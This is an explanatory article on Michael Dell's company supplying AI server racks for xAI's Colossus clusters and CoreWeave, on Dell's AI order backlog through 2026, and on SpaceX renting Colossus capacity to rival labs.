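# Michael Dell and the supply of AI supercomputers to xAI and other frontier labs

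## June 2024: Dell announces that it is building servers for xAI

Michael Dell founded Dell Technologies in 1984 and is its chairman and chief executive. The American company makes personal computers, servers and data storage. An early quarterly report that Dell shared in 2026 showed the company making nearly $135,000 in three months, according to *Dell founder shows how a $100 billion empire started 42 years ago* (Morales, 2026). The business has since moved towards the machines on which other companies train and run artificial intelligence. "Today the most relevant topic is AI infrastructure," Dell said in an interview, *Michael Dell On 'Being Super Committed' To The Channel* (Burke, 2026).

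On 19 June 2024, Michael Dell announced on X, Elon Musk's social network, that his company was building an "AI factory" with the chip designer Nvidia for xAI. The servers were for a site in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI named Colossus. Musk had launched xAI in July 2023 as a rival to OpenAI, and it released its chatbot, Grok, that November. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026.

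### From chip to trained model

Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the computing needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs nearly all the GPUs in Dell's AI machines. Its leading GPU in mid-2024 was the H100, which server makers bought in sets of eight, already mounted on one board.

The server maker builds a computer, called an AI server, around that board by adding conventional processors, memory, storage, network cards, power supplies and cooling, and then tests it. Dell's model for xAI, the PowerEdge XE9680, holds eight GPUs. Several servers go into a rack, a cabinet with its own power, cooling and networking. A server maker can wire and test a whole rack before it leaves the plant, which matters a good deal to a customer in a hurry.

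The buyer provides the building, electricity and cooling water, and links the racks into a cluster. A frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) then runs its training on that cluster. In Memphis, xAI was both the buyer and the lab. Many labs instead rent, often from a GPU cloud such as CoreWeave, which buys thousands of GPUs and sells time on them.

*How Dell Is Beating Supermicro* (Patel, Nishball and Goh, 2024) explained that the largest cloud companies tend to buy directly from contract manufacturers such as Quanta and Wistron because they need far less service than other customers. Branded server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and HPE sell to most of the other buyers: ordinary companies, governments, newer GPU clouds, and labs like xAI that build for themselves.

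### The post and Musk's replies

Michael Dell posted a photograph of server racks with one sentence: "We're building a Dell AI factory with @nvidia to power @grok for @xai @elonmusk." "Dell AI Factory" is a brand name for the company's package of AI servers, storage, networking, software and services, but a reader could easily have thought that Dell was putting up a plant or was doing the whole job itself.

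Musk narrowed the claim the same day, replying that xAI was building a supercomputer and that Dell was assembling "half of the racks", as quoted by Entrepreneur. When another user asked who was building the other half, he answered "SMC", meaning Super Micro Computer, the Californian server maker usually called Supermicro. Data Center Dynamics reported that exchange and added that nobody had said how the two companies would divide the GPU clusters. Constellation Research's *Dell Technologies, Supermicro building xAI supercomputer* (2024) gave the same even split, also from Musk's replies.

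The public terms of this very large purchase came from a handful of social media posts. The analyst Patrick Moorhead said in Futurum Group's *Dell Tech x.AI Ai Deal* that it "took a while to piece it together". A Dell spokesperson confirmed one detail by email, telling Bloomberg that xAI would use the XE9680, according to *Nvidia and Dell shares rise on news of 'AI factory'* (Thomson, 2024). Neither Michael Dell's post nor Musk's replies gave a price for the order.

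US stock markets were closed on 19 June for a public holiday, so investors reacted on Thursday 20 June. Dell's shares rose by as much as 8.3%, but by 10:56 in New York they were up only about 1%, at $150.63. Supermicro's were up 8.2%, after rising by as much as 10%, and Nvidia's were up 2.5%. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors saw the order as a clear victory for Dell over Supermicro.

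### How a latecomer won half the racks

Dell would have been an odd choice a year or so earlier. Patel and colleagues, writing three weeks before the announcement, called the company "extremely late to AI servers". Dell's only server for the A100, the Nvidia GPU that preceded the H100, had four GPUs, which suited the smaller market for scientific computing. AI developers wanted eight-GPU servers, such as the A100 servers OpenAI used to train and run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dell was late again with an eight-GPU H100 server, and Nvidia treated Dell as its lowest-priority partner. Through 2023 and into 2024, many buyers outside the big clouds in practice had only one supplier, Supermicro.

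By the spring of 2024, Dell's position had reversed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Dell's booth at Nvidia's conference and chanted Dell's name. Patel and colleagues now ranked Dell as arguably Nvidia's top priority among the branded server makers. Dell had won business from CoreWeave, Tesla and xAI, the three largest GPU buyers that used these makers.

It is harder to establish why Dell won. A common explanation at the time was that Nvidia, which was short of GPUs, favoured Dell with a generous allocation, and customers bought from Dell because it had the chips. Patel and colleagues rejected this, arguing that a customer could order a GPU server from either Dell or Supermicro and have it by the third quarter. But Supermicro's finance chief, David Weigand, told an investment conference that supply was the only thing holding back his company's growth, in remarks that Constellation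 Research reported in the week of the announcement. Both statements can be true, since delivery times may shorten while a supplier still has more orders than parts. In its statement to Bloomberg, Dell credited its "size, scale and breadth of solutions".

Musk named his suppliers in his replies but didn't say why he chose them. The simplest explanation is probably that xAI wanted an enormous number of servers within weeks, and two suppliers could assemble and deliver them faster than one. That would also explain the even split. But this is an inference, and the public facts would fit about as well if xAI had preferred some feature of Dell's service or financing.

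### What the order was worth

The $3 billion figure most often attached to the June announcement came from Woo Jin Ho, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst whom Thomson quoted. Ho expected Dell to supply about half the servers and Supermicro the rest. He estimated that if the machines were for Grok 3, xAI's next major model, and it needed 100,000 H100s, the "xAI server deal might be worth $3 billion", at $1 million a rack.

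Dividing $3 billion by $1 million gives 3,000 racks, which works out to about 33 of the 100,000 GPUs per rack. Each server holds eight GPUs, so Ho presumably assumed four servers, or 32 GPUs, per rack.

Supermicro's racks held twice as many GPUs. Patrick Kennedy of the technology site ServeTheHome toured the finished cluster and found eight servers of eight GPUs in each rack, or 64 GPUs per rack (Kennedy, 2024, *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*). At that density, 100,000 GPUs need 1,563 racks. If each rack still costs $1 million, the total cost falls by almost half.

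| GPUs per rack | Price per rack | Racks for 100,000 GPUs | Total | Price per GPU, server included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 (Ho's estimate) | $1 million | 3,000 | $3.0 billion | $30,000 |
| 64 (Supermicro's racks) | $1 million | 1,563 | $1.6 billion | $15,600 |
| 64, at Ho's price per GPU | $1.92 million | 1,563 | $3.0 billion | $30,000 |

The middle row is the least believable. GPUs account for most of an AI server's cost, so a rack with twice as many should cost nearly twice as much. Holding the price per GPU steady makes more sense, and it brings the total back to $3 billion. Ho's estimate therefore holds up better than his rack arithmetic. He was in effect guessing that xAI would pay about $30,000 for each GPU and its share of the server, or $240,000 for an eight-GPU machine.

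Ho's $3 billion figure covers both suppliers. His wording is ambiguous, but he calculated the figure from all 100,000 GPUs. If it covered only Dell's half, each GPU would cost $60,000 and each million-dollar rack would hold just two servers. On Ho's assumptions, Dell's share was about $1.5 billion.

Even that depends on what "half" meant. Musk spoke of half the racks; Ho spoke of half the server volume. Kennedy counted GPUs only in Supermicro's racks, so Dell's may have held a different number. Suppose that Dell packed 32 GPUs into a rack, Supermicro packed 64, and each delivered the same number of racks. Dell would then have supplied a third of the GPUs, worth about $1.0 billion at Ho's price. A range of $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion seems fair for Dell's share of the first 100,000, and no contract or company filing stands behind either end of it. (The $5 billion order that news outlets later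 reported is a separate matter.)

A sum of $1.5 billion was nearly two fifths of the $3.85 billion that Supermicro had taken in during its most recent reported quarter. Dell was a much bigger company with many other lines of business, which may partly explain why its shares moved less that morning.

### The first cluster in Memphis

Before Memphis, xAI mostly used other companies' machines. Data Center Dynamics reported that it rented around 16,000 H100s from Oracle and also used Amazon's cloud and spare room in X's data centres. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have roughly six times as many GPUs as xAI rented from Oracle, all on one site. Musk also talked of adding 300,000 of Nvidia's next-generation B200 GPUs from the summer of 2025.

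xAI saved time by not putting up a building. It took over a disused factory on Paul R. Lowry Road, the former Electrolux plant according to gentic.news, and fitted it out as a data centre. Kennedy described four halls of about 25,000 GPUs each. Supermicro's racks stood in groups of eight, so that 512 GPUs and their network switches formed a small cluster inside the large one.

Much of the design was meant to remove heat. Coolant ran over the hottest chips in each server and carried their heat to a pumping unit at the bottom of the rack, which transferred it to the building's water pipes. Fans still cooled the memory, power supplies and network cards. The air they blew out passed through a radiator in the rack's rear door, so it returned to the hall at about the temperature at which it had entered the rack, and xAI didn't need huge air-conditioning systems.

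The network used Ethernet, the same family of technology as an office network, whereas many supercomputers use a specialised system called InfiniBand. Each eight-GPU server had nine links of 400 gigabits per second, one for each GPU and one for its conventional processors, for a total of 3.6 terabits per second. During training, thousands of GPUs start and stop work together, and the resulting millisecond-long jumps in power demand strained the supply. The builders put Tesla's Megapack batteries between the power source and the servers to absorb these jumps.

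All this describes Supermicro's half. Kennedy noted that nearly all the storage servers he saw were Supermicro's too. Supermicro paid for the tour and published the article, Musk's team approved the visit, and Kennedy wrote that he had deliberately left some things vague. No comparable public tour of Dell's racks exists, so their density, cooling and exact number remain unknown.

The speed of the work became the best-known fact about Colossus. Kennedy gave 122 days. Two years later, SpaceX repeated the figure in the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which says that the company brought the first cluster online in that time by "repurposing the shell of an existing factory". The figure is still the builder's own count, but it is more credible there than in a post by Musk because a company faces legal liability for misstatements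 in a prospectus. SpaceX compared it with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre, but that benchmark is for construction on empty land, and some of the time saved came from starting with an existing building.

The start date of the 122-day count is also unclear. Musk announced the working cluster on 2 September 2024, and 122 days before that is 3 May, but xAI selected its Memphis site only in June, according to Fortune (2024). Either xAI began work before the choice was public or the count includes preparation elsewhere. Both are plausible, and both would put the start well before Michael Dell's post, which came 75 days before Musk's announcement. The racks in the photograph in the post suggest that the company was already assembling servers by then.

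### Michael Dell's account, two years on

On 3 December 2026 Michael Dell talked about the project on the investment podcast *Invest Like the Best*. His account is available only second-hand, through a short Chinese item from DoNews, *迈克尔·戴尔称马斯克是史上最苛刻客户* ("Michael Dell calls Musk the most demanding customer ever", 2026). DoNews states that an AI model generated the text, so the exact wording and smaller details may be inaccurate.

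According to that summary, Musk tracked progress by the hour and often called early in the morning to ask why something was late. Dell's staff assembled the racks in advance, and the machines were running within 24 hours of reaching the old Electrolux factory. Musk gathered mobile generators from across the United States and combined them with Tesla batteries to power the site. Michael Dell reportedly said his company tried everything it could to find the resources to keep up.

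Parts of this fit other evidence. Kennedy saw the batteries, and assembling racks beforehand is the obvious way to save days on site, since it moves the slow work of cabling and fault-finding to a plant equipped for it. Dell has since advertised a similar speed. NVIDIA's *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories* credits Dell's staff with building, testing, shipping, retesting and handing over a rack in 24 hours. Those racks were of a later and more complicated design, the GB200 NVL72, which has 1.2 million parts and links 72 GPUs to work as one machine. This is a supplier's praise for a partner, and is weak evidence of what happened in Memphis in 2024.

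The one-day figure is for a single rack. For the whole cluster, Nvidia put the time from the first rack's arrival to the start of training at 19 days. A rack can pass its tests within hours, but training cannot start until thousands of servers can exchange data reliably.

Michael Dell had commercial reasons to tell the story this way, and had been using xAI as a showcase for other buyers. "You don't need your own (xAI) Colossus, but you do need AI," he told customers in Dell's *The Road to an AI Revolution*, and he promised them the lessons his engineers had learned on the giant systems. A story of dawn phone calls and one-day installation supports that pitch. It may also be accurate, and the 122-day build makes calls at odd hours plausible.

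With the first cluster running, Musk said in his 2 September post, which Fortune reproduced, that Colossus would double to 200,000 GPUs within a few months, including 50,000 of Nvidia's newer H200s. At eight GPUs per server, the expansion would require another 12,500 servers.

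## November 2024 to 2025: the reported $5 billion order and the first deliveries to CoreWeave

While xAI was filling Colossus with eight-GPU servers, Nvidia was preparing their much larger replacement, the 72-GPU GB200 NVL72 rack. Dell shipped its first NVL72 racks to CoreWeave in November 2024. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that xAI was close to ordering more than $5 billion worth of GB200 servers from Dell. Dell soon confirmed new business with xAI but didn't give the amount.

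### Seventy-two GPUs in one machine

The eight GPUs in an H100 server exchange data over Nvidia's fast NVLink connections, but data bound for any other server has to cross the slower cluster network. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory between them. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so an operator has to split it between servers and accept the network's delays.

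The NVL72 extends NVLink to the whole rack. It contains 36 Nvidia superchips, each with one conventional processor (CPU) and two GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Dell close to inking $5B+ AI server deal with xAI* (2025). Switches connect all 72 GPUs, so software can treat them much like one large GPU. CoreWeave said each rack has 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory, according to CRN's *CoreWeave Partners With Dell Technologies To ‘Empower Enterprises to Harness AI’*. It also advertised speeds up to 30 times those of the previous generation for running trillion-parameter models, but only up to four times for training. Both figures are a seller's best cases, and the training figure matters more to a lab building a training cluster.

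Nvidia packs the GPUs tightly partly because the copper cables that carry NVLink work only over short distances. This concentrates the heat. Shilov, in *Dell ships first Nvidia Blackwell server racks*, put the power draw at up to 120 kilowatts a rack, compared with 40 for H100-generation racks. Nearly all of that power becomes heat inside one cabinet, and fans can't move enough air to remove it. The NVL72 therefore needs liquid cooling, as Supermicro's racks in Memphis did, and the customer must have suitable pipes and a much stronger power supply before the first rack arrives.

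### What Dell does before delivery

The industry numbers the stages of assembly. At level 10 a factory builds a complete server, at level 11 it mounts and cables the servers in a rack, and at level 12 it tests the racks together as a working system. Dell already offered the later stages for its eight-GPU machines. Its marketing included an example of eight racks, each with eight XE9680 servers, or 64 GPUs. Supermicro's half of Colossus also had 64 GPUs per rack, but the marketing example doesn't establish what Dell sent to Memphis.

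Rack assembly is nearly essential for the NVL72, because its 72 GPUs work as one machine only after somebody installs the switches, cables and coolant loops between them. ServeTheHome's *Inside the Dell Factory that Builds AI Factories* described how workers at Dell's Franklin plant build each rack to the customer's specification, generally starting with the cheaper parts, such as rails, cooling and power equipment, and adding the expensive ones later. They then switch the machines on in test rooms. Each rack draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, so each room needs power and cooling on the scale of a small data centre. According to ServeTheHome, Dell appeared to be planning to alternate the rooms, producing one generation of machines in one while it prepared another room for the next generation.

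Nvidia wrote in 2025 that one of Dell's American factories could ship thousands of Nvidia's new Blackwell GPUs in a week. It added that one of Dell's largest customers had chosen the company to deploy 100,000 GPUs in six weeks, or nearly 17,000 a week. Michael Dell may have been describing the same project in his 2025 conference speech, when he said that 110,000 GPUs in 2,800 racks had gone from a blank sheet of paper to operation in weeks. Both Dell and Nvidia cited 27,000 miles of network cable, and neither named the customer.

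xAI is an obvious candidate, since few companies were building anything so large so quickly. The rack count is puzzling, however. It works out at 39 GPUs per rack, so the racks can't all have been NVL72s. Many may have held storage, network switches or older servers.

### The first racks at CoreWeave

Michael Dell announced the first GB200 NVL72 shipment on X in November 2024. Benzinga's *Dell Ships First 72-Nvidia GPU Monster* quotes him as writing, "The AI rocket just got a massive boost!" CRN's version has "AI and HPC rocket" (HPC is high-performance computing, the older business of scientific supercomputers). He also said that Dell was "the first in the world" to ship the system. Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, made the narrower claim that the racks were the industry's first "enterprise-ready" ones, and CoreWeave wrote of the first GB200 NVL72 "from Dell".

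Dell and CoreWeave announced a formal agreement on 9 December. According to a footnote in the release (Dell, 2024), Dell had already included the order in the $4.5 billion AI backlog (orders accepted but not yet delivered) that it reported for its third quarter. Adding the deal to that backlog would therefore count it twice.

To ship first, Dell needed early chips from Nvidia and a finished rack to put them in, so the delivery is good evidence of both its access to chips and its engineering speed. But Shilov noted that CoreWeave bought only Nvidia GPUs and received preferential treatment in return, so the chips may have come early as much because of CoreWeave's place in the queue as Dell's.

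The early deliveries were not necessarily large. The first GB200s used an early version of the chip that was hard to manufacture, and Shilov warned readers not to expect many. NVIDIA later announced that thousands of the new GPUs were running at CoreWeave, but even 5,000 would fill only about 70 racks, and Dell may not have built them all. HPE soon announced its own first GB200 NVL72 shipment, in a release carried by TechPowerUp. Benzinga cited forecasts of 20,000 to 25,000 similar systems for 2025, so a supplier that missed the first delivery could still win most of the market.

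Dell was first again on 3 July 2025, when it and CoreWeave announced the delivery of a GB300 NVL72, about seven months after the GB200. The new rack had the same number of GPUs and CPUs, but each GPU could draw up to 1,400 watts, or about 100 kilowatts for all 72. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time* gave its speed as 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion calculations a second) when running models with four-bit numbers. That was 50% faster than the GB200 rack. CoreWeave had advertised 1.4 exaflops for the older rack, but that figure presumably counted a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the theoretical speed. The GB300 rack had 40 terabytes of memory, including 20 on its GPUs.

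Dell called this an "initial rack deployment", and CoreWeave planned to bring more online during the year. ServeTheHome's *Dell and CoreWeave Show Off First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack* (2025) described it as "more of an early rack" and noted that many GB200 installations were still under way. Dell used the same server model, the PowerEdge XE9712, for both generations, which probably helped it move so fast. The short interval was awkward for buyers, though. Only months after the GB200 had reached its first customer, Tom's Hardware argued that a cloud company would do better to buy the newer GB300.

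### The reported order from xAI

Dell had to compete for orders from Musk's companies. HPE had recently won a $1 billion contract to supply AI servers to X, beating bids from Dell and Supermicro, according to TechRadar's *xAI could sign a $5 billion deal with Dell* (2025). The servers may have been for running Grok. Dell and Supermicro lost despite having supplied the first Colossus racks between them. Dell had said in December 2024 that it was working to win an "unfair share" of the remaining work in Memphis.

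On 14 February 2025, Bloomberg's *Dell Nears $5 Billion AI Server Deal for Elon Musk’s xAI* reported that Dell was in "advanced stages" of securing a deal worth more than $5 billion to supply xAI with servers containing GB200 chips, for delivery that year. Some of Bloomberg's unnamed sources cautioned that details might still change. Dell and Nvidia declined to comment, and xAI didn't respond. Dell's shares rose by as much as 6% that day and closed almost 4% higher.

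Other outlets repeated the story but relied on Bloomberg, so they added no evidence. TechRadar wrote that the deal would "surely" go ahead. Dell claimed to have deployed tens of thousands of GPUs in Memphis, but SiliconANGLE reported tens of thousands of servers. At eight GPUs per server, that overstates the claim eightfold.

On 27 February, Dell confirmed that xAI had placed an order at about the time Bloomberg described. In the company's results release, which StorageNewsletter (2025) reproduced, Clarke said that "deals we've booked with xAI and others" had brought its AI server backlog to roughly $9 billion. He told analysts the same day that Dell had booked these deals in February. He didn't disclose the size of xAI's order, which machines it was for, or how much of the backlog increase came from the "others".

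Dell's figures allow a rough check on the amount. Its backlog was $4.1 billion at the end of January, so it grew by about $4.9 billion in four weeks, even though the company was still shipping servers. Dell shipped $1.8 billion of servers in the whole quarter. At an even pace, it would have shipped about $0.5 billion in those four weeks, which would put new orders at about $5.4 billion.

An xAI order of just over $5 billion fits within that total only if all the other customers together ordered very little. Or xAI may have committed to part of the purchase in February and the rest later. Dell booked $12.1 billion in the full quarter, more than enough to include a second instalment. Clarke's prepared remarks didn't mention xAI when Dell announced the $12.1 billion in May. The $5 billion figure is therefore plausible, but Bloomberg's unnamed sources are still the only direct evidence for it.

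### How many GPUs $5 billion would buy

ServeTheHome used a price of about $3.7 million for a GB200 NVL72 rack. At that price, $5 billion would buy 1,351 racks, or about 97,000 GPUs at 72 per rack. At $4 million per rack, it would buy slightly fewer. Bloomberg described a deal for servers, but such orders can also include storage, networking and services, so the last row of the table is based on the assumption that these took a fifth of the money.

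| Price per rack | Spent on racks | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.7 million | $5 billion | 1,351 | 97,000 |
| $4 million | $5 billion | 1,250 | 90,000 |
| $4 million | $4 billion | 1,000 | 72,000 |

The price works out at $51,000 to $56,000 per GPU, including its share of the rack. Ho's estimate for the first Colossus order implied about $30,000. xAI would have been buying about as many GPUs as the whole first cluster contained, but much faster ones.

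These numbers are too large for the original Colossus site. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) estimated in September 2025 that the site had about 200,000 H100s and H200s but only about 30,000 GB200s. If xAI took delivery of the whole order, most of it must have gone elsewhere.

The order was probably for Colossus 2, which xAI started on 7 March 2025, three weeks after Bloomberg's story, when it acquired a large warehouse in Memphis. By 22 August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had counted 119 chillers on the site and estimated they could cool about 110,000 GB200s drawing 200 megawatts. That is 131 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs, which matches the power draw of the racks in Dell's factory. An order of 90,000 to 97,000 GPUs would have used more than four fifths of this capacity.

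But xAI may have installed fewer GPUs than the site could cool. A post by Musk showed some racks in place by July. Nvidia had allocated the GPUs that would fill the site, but in September xAI still had to raise the money for them, so some of Dell's deliveries may have slipped beyond the autumn. xAI may also have bought part of its GB200s from another server maker, as it had with the first cluster, in which case Dell's order was smaller or went partly to a different site.

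### Dell's AI orders and backlog in 2025

Dell (2026) reported AI server revenue of $24.7 billion for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 January 2026, up from $9.3 billion the year before. If Dell delivered a $5 billion xAI order in full during that year, the order accounted for about a fifth of this revenue and equalled more than half of the previous year's total.

The quarterly figures varied widely. Each closing backlog in the table equals the previous one plus new orders, minus shipments. The two figures marked "about" were calculated this way.

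| Quarter | New AI orders | AI servers shipped | Backlog at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to January 2025 | $1.7 billion | $2.1 billion | $4.1 billion |
| February to April 2025 | $12.1 billion | $1.8 billion | $14.4 billion |
| May to July 2025 | about $5.5 billion | $8.2 billion | $11.7 billion |
| August to October 2025 | $12.3 billion | $5.6 billion | $18.4 billion |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | $34 billion | about $9.4 billion | $43 billion |

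Clarke attributed weak AI server orders at the end of 2024 to customers working through "technology changes", the move from the H100 generation to Blackwell. Orders then jumped to $12.1 billion from February to April, which Clarke noted in CRN Asia's *Dell COO Jeff Clarke* was more than Dell's AI server shipments for the whole previous fiscal year.

Few of those orders became revenue at once. Clarke told analysts in May that customers first had to finish their buildings and obtain power and liquid cooling, while Dell coordinated a very complicated supply of parts. Dell's finance chief, Yvonne McGill, expected shipments to jump to about $7 billion in the next quarter as the company fulfilled some of its large deals. They reached $8.2 billion, according to Otto (2025). The timing is consistent with a delivery to xAI, since GB200 racks appeared at Colossus 2 in July, but also with a large delivery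 to CoreWeave.

Dell raised its forecast for the year's AI shipments twice, from at least $15 billion to $20 billion and then to about $25 billion. Futurum Group's *Dell Technologies Q3 FY 2026* reported that orders recovered to $12.3 billion from August to October. Constellation Research's *Dell Technologies ups AI server shipment outlook amid strong Q3* (2025) quoted Clarke, who by then was describing demand from newer GPU clouds, governments and ordinary companies.

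In Fortune's *Dell's CFO is using AI agents to run his finance team* (2026), Dell's new finance chief, David Kennedy, put orders at $34 billion for the last quarter and $64 billion for the year, so the last quarter's orders exceeded those of the previous three combined. A $5 billion order would have made up about two fifths of what Dell booked from February to April 2025, but only 8% of its orders for the year.

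## 2026: a record backlog, and Colossus rented to rival labs

Dell began its 2027 fiscal year in February 2026 with $43 billion of AI orders still to deliver. By the end of October the backlog had reached $132.3 billion, even though Dell recorded $54.5 billion of AI server revenue over that period. During the same months, xAI became part of SpaceX, which began renting much of its computing capacity to Grok's competitors.

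### How the backlog tripled

The table's first-quarter figures come from Shrivastava (2026) in *Dell postQ*, the second-quarter figures from Dell's *Record Results Reflect Compounding Advantages*, and the third-quarter figures from the results Dell (2026) released on 24 November. The last column checks each backlog against the previous one, using the quarter's orders and revenue.

| Quarter | New AI orders | AI server revenue | Backlog at the end | Backlog as calculated |
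|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2026 | $24.3 billion | $16.1 billion | $51.3 billion | $51.2 billion |
| May to July 2026 | $60.9 billion | $16.4 billion | $95.0 billion | $95.8 billion |
| August to October 2026 | $60.2 billion | $22.0 billion | $132.3 billion | $133.2 billion |

Dell entered August with a backlog of $95.0 billion, booked $60.2 billion in orders and delivered $22.0 billion. That implies a backlog of $133.2 billion at the end of October, $0.9 billion more than Dell reported. The same calculation for the previous quarter is also too high by a similar amount. Rounding can explain only part of this, because the calculation from the end of April to the end of October gives $134.0 billion, which is $1.7 billion too high. Some customers may have cancelled or reduced their orders, or prices may have changed. The discrepancy is little more than 1% of the backlog.

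Orders from May to July nearly matched the $64 billion Dell had booked in the entire previous fiscal year. They fell by $0.7 billion in the following quarter, so Clarke's statement that demand "continues to accelerate" doesn't quite fit the order figures. He may have meant future business, since he told analysts that Dell's sales pipeline for the next five quarters held more customers than Dell had served so far.

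Deliveries have grown much more slowly than orders. Dell raised its full-year forecast of AI server revenue from $74.0 billion to $78.0 billion, according to CBINEWS's *戴尔科技集团公布 2027 财年第三财季财报* (2026), a Chinese version of the results. The new forecast implies $23.5 billion in the final quarter. At that pace, Dell would need about 17 months to clear October's backlog, even if it took no new orders.

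Clarke blamed a shortage of parts. He said the gap between component supply and demand was still widening and that he expected memory to stay scarce well into 2027 (Burke, 2026, *Dell AI Backlog Hits $132.3B*). He also said Dell gets a rack running within six hours of delivery, but that speed is little help to a customer whose rack still lacks memory chips.

Clarke also called the backlog "fully vetted", meaning that Dell examines each buyer's finances, building, power and cooling. He said no customer had rescheduled an order. This is the seller's own account, but it is fairly specific, and widespread postponements would soon show up in quarterly revenue.

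### Why SpaceX rents out machines bought for Grok

SpaceX's acquisition of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026. xAI had acquired X in March 2025, so one company now owned the rockets, the social network, Grok and both Colossus sites. The merger also meant that SpaceX had to publish xAI's finances before its stock market listing in June.

SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, had $12.7 billion of capital spending and $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025. xAI's reported $5 billion order from Dell that February would have been about two fifths of that spending. The accounts are consistent with the order but don't confirm it. The spending also had to cover buildings, power equipment and other suppliers' servers, and it may not include any leased machines.

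SpaceX's AI spending then rose sharply, to $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. According to S&P Global (2026), it reached $15.8 billion in the second quarter, more than the company spent on AI in all of 2025.

Grok didn't need all of this capacity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* that Grok lagged behind OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude in both revenue and ability. Other labs were short of GPUs and would pay a premium for machines they could use immediately. Sean Cray, an analyst at the credit-rating company Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that renting out capacity gave SpaceX a way to earn money from AI that didn't depend on Grok.

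The original Colossus also had a technical drawback for training. In May 2026 its more than 220,000 GPUs were still a mixture of the H100 and GB200 generations, according to *SpaceX Awards Foxconn A Part In A Huge $52 Billion Order* (Saleem, 2026). GPUs in a large training run work in step, so older chips slow down newer ones. The mixture matters less for answering users' questions, since the operator can send each question to a group of identical machines.

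Saleem adds that xAI was using 11% of the site's computing power, but the source is a post on X. The figure could mean that GPUs were idle or that those in use ran inefficiently. SpaceX was training its next major model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2.

### What the tenants pay

SpaceX signed with Anthropic in May 2026, with Google on 5 June, and with Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops open models, later in June.

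| Tenant | Monthly fee | Period at the full fee | GPUs | Either side may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | July 2026 to May 2029 | about 325,000 | on 90 days' notice |
| Google | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | about 110,000 | on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | July 2026 to the end of 2029 | not public | on 90 days' notice after the first three months |

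Willison (2026) quotes the passage of SpaceX's prospectus that contains the Anthropic terms. The deal covers "select compute capacity" at both Colossus and Colossus 2, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) called it an expanded deal, which probably explains why Saleem gives a figure of 220,000 GPUs, all at the original Colossus, while Quiroz-Gutierrez counts about 325,000 across the sites.

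Google's contract is worth about $30 billion if it runs to the end, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, explains from the filing that if SpaceX failed to provide all the GPUs by 30 September, Google could, after a further month, either leave the contract or keep the GPUs provided at a proportionally lower fee. Google described the arrangement as short-term capacity for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for companies, according to Samaa TV.

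Reflection's agreement gives it access to GB300s at Colossus 2. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* pointed out that the money was flowing in a circle, since Nvidia had invested $800 million in Reflection, which was now paying SpaceX to use Nvidia's chips.

Dividing the fees by the GPU counts gives about $3,850 a month per GPU for Anthropic and $8,360 for Google. Google's newer hardware probably explains much of the difference, since Saleem places its capacity mainly at Colossus 2, while Anthropic's includes many H100s and H200s. At Google's rate, $150 million would rent about 18,000 GPUs, a rough estimate of Reflection's share.

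Renting was attractive at that rate. A GB300 rack costs around $4 million and holds 72 GPUs. If SpaceX rented out each GPU for $8,360 a month, it would collect $602,000 a month and recover the price of the rack in under seven months. It would still have to pay for electricity, buildings, networking and staff. The filing also doesn't specify which generation of GPU Google receives.

If all three contracts ran their full course, SpaceX would collect about $80 billion. The firm commitments are far smaller. Anthropic could leave after paying about $3.75 billion for its 90 days of notice. If Google gave notice at the start of January 2027, it would have paid the full fee for about six months, or $5.5 billion. SpaceX can also end the contracts and take the GPUs back for Grok. Sridhar Tayur, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article that tenants might leave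 if they found cheaper capacity.

For now, the rents are a large source of income for SpaceX, whose AI revenue rose from $0.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $2.6 billion in the second. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reported that "Customer B", apparently Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of the company's total revenue in the second quarter.

AI revenue then reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Three months of full fees from Anthropic and Reflection come to $4.2 billion, more than half of that revenue. But SpaceX's capital spending across all its businesses was $19.6 billion that quarter, so the rents paid for only part of the expansion.

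### Three routes from Dell to a frontier lab

Dell can sell servers directly to a lab, as it did to xAI in 2024. In such a sale, the lab chooses the supplier, owns the machines and runs its own models on them.

A lab can also use Dell machines without a Dell contract by renting them through a GPU cloud such as CoreWeave. OpenAI has been a CoreWeave customer since 2025, and Anthropic signed a multi-year infrastructure deal with the company in April 2026. CoreWeave has other suppliers, so its customers may well be using machines from one of those instead.

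CoreWeave has remained Dell's partner for first deliveries. By 31 May 2026, Dell was shipping it racks of Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, according to Converge Digest's *Dell Ships Liquid-Cooled Racks with Vera Rubin NVL72 to CoreWeave* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang mentioned the shipment at the Computex trade show in Taiwan.

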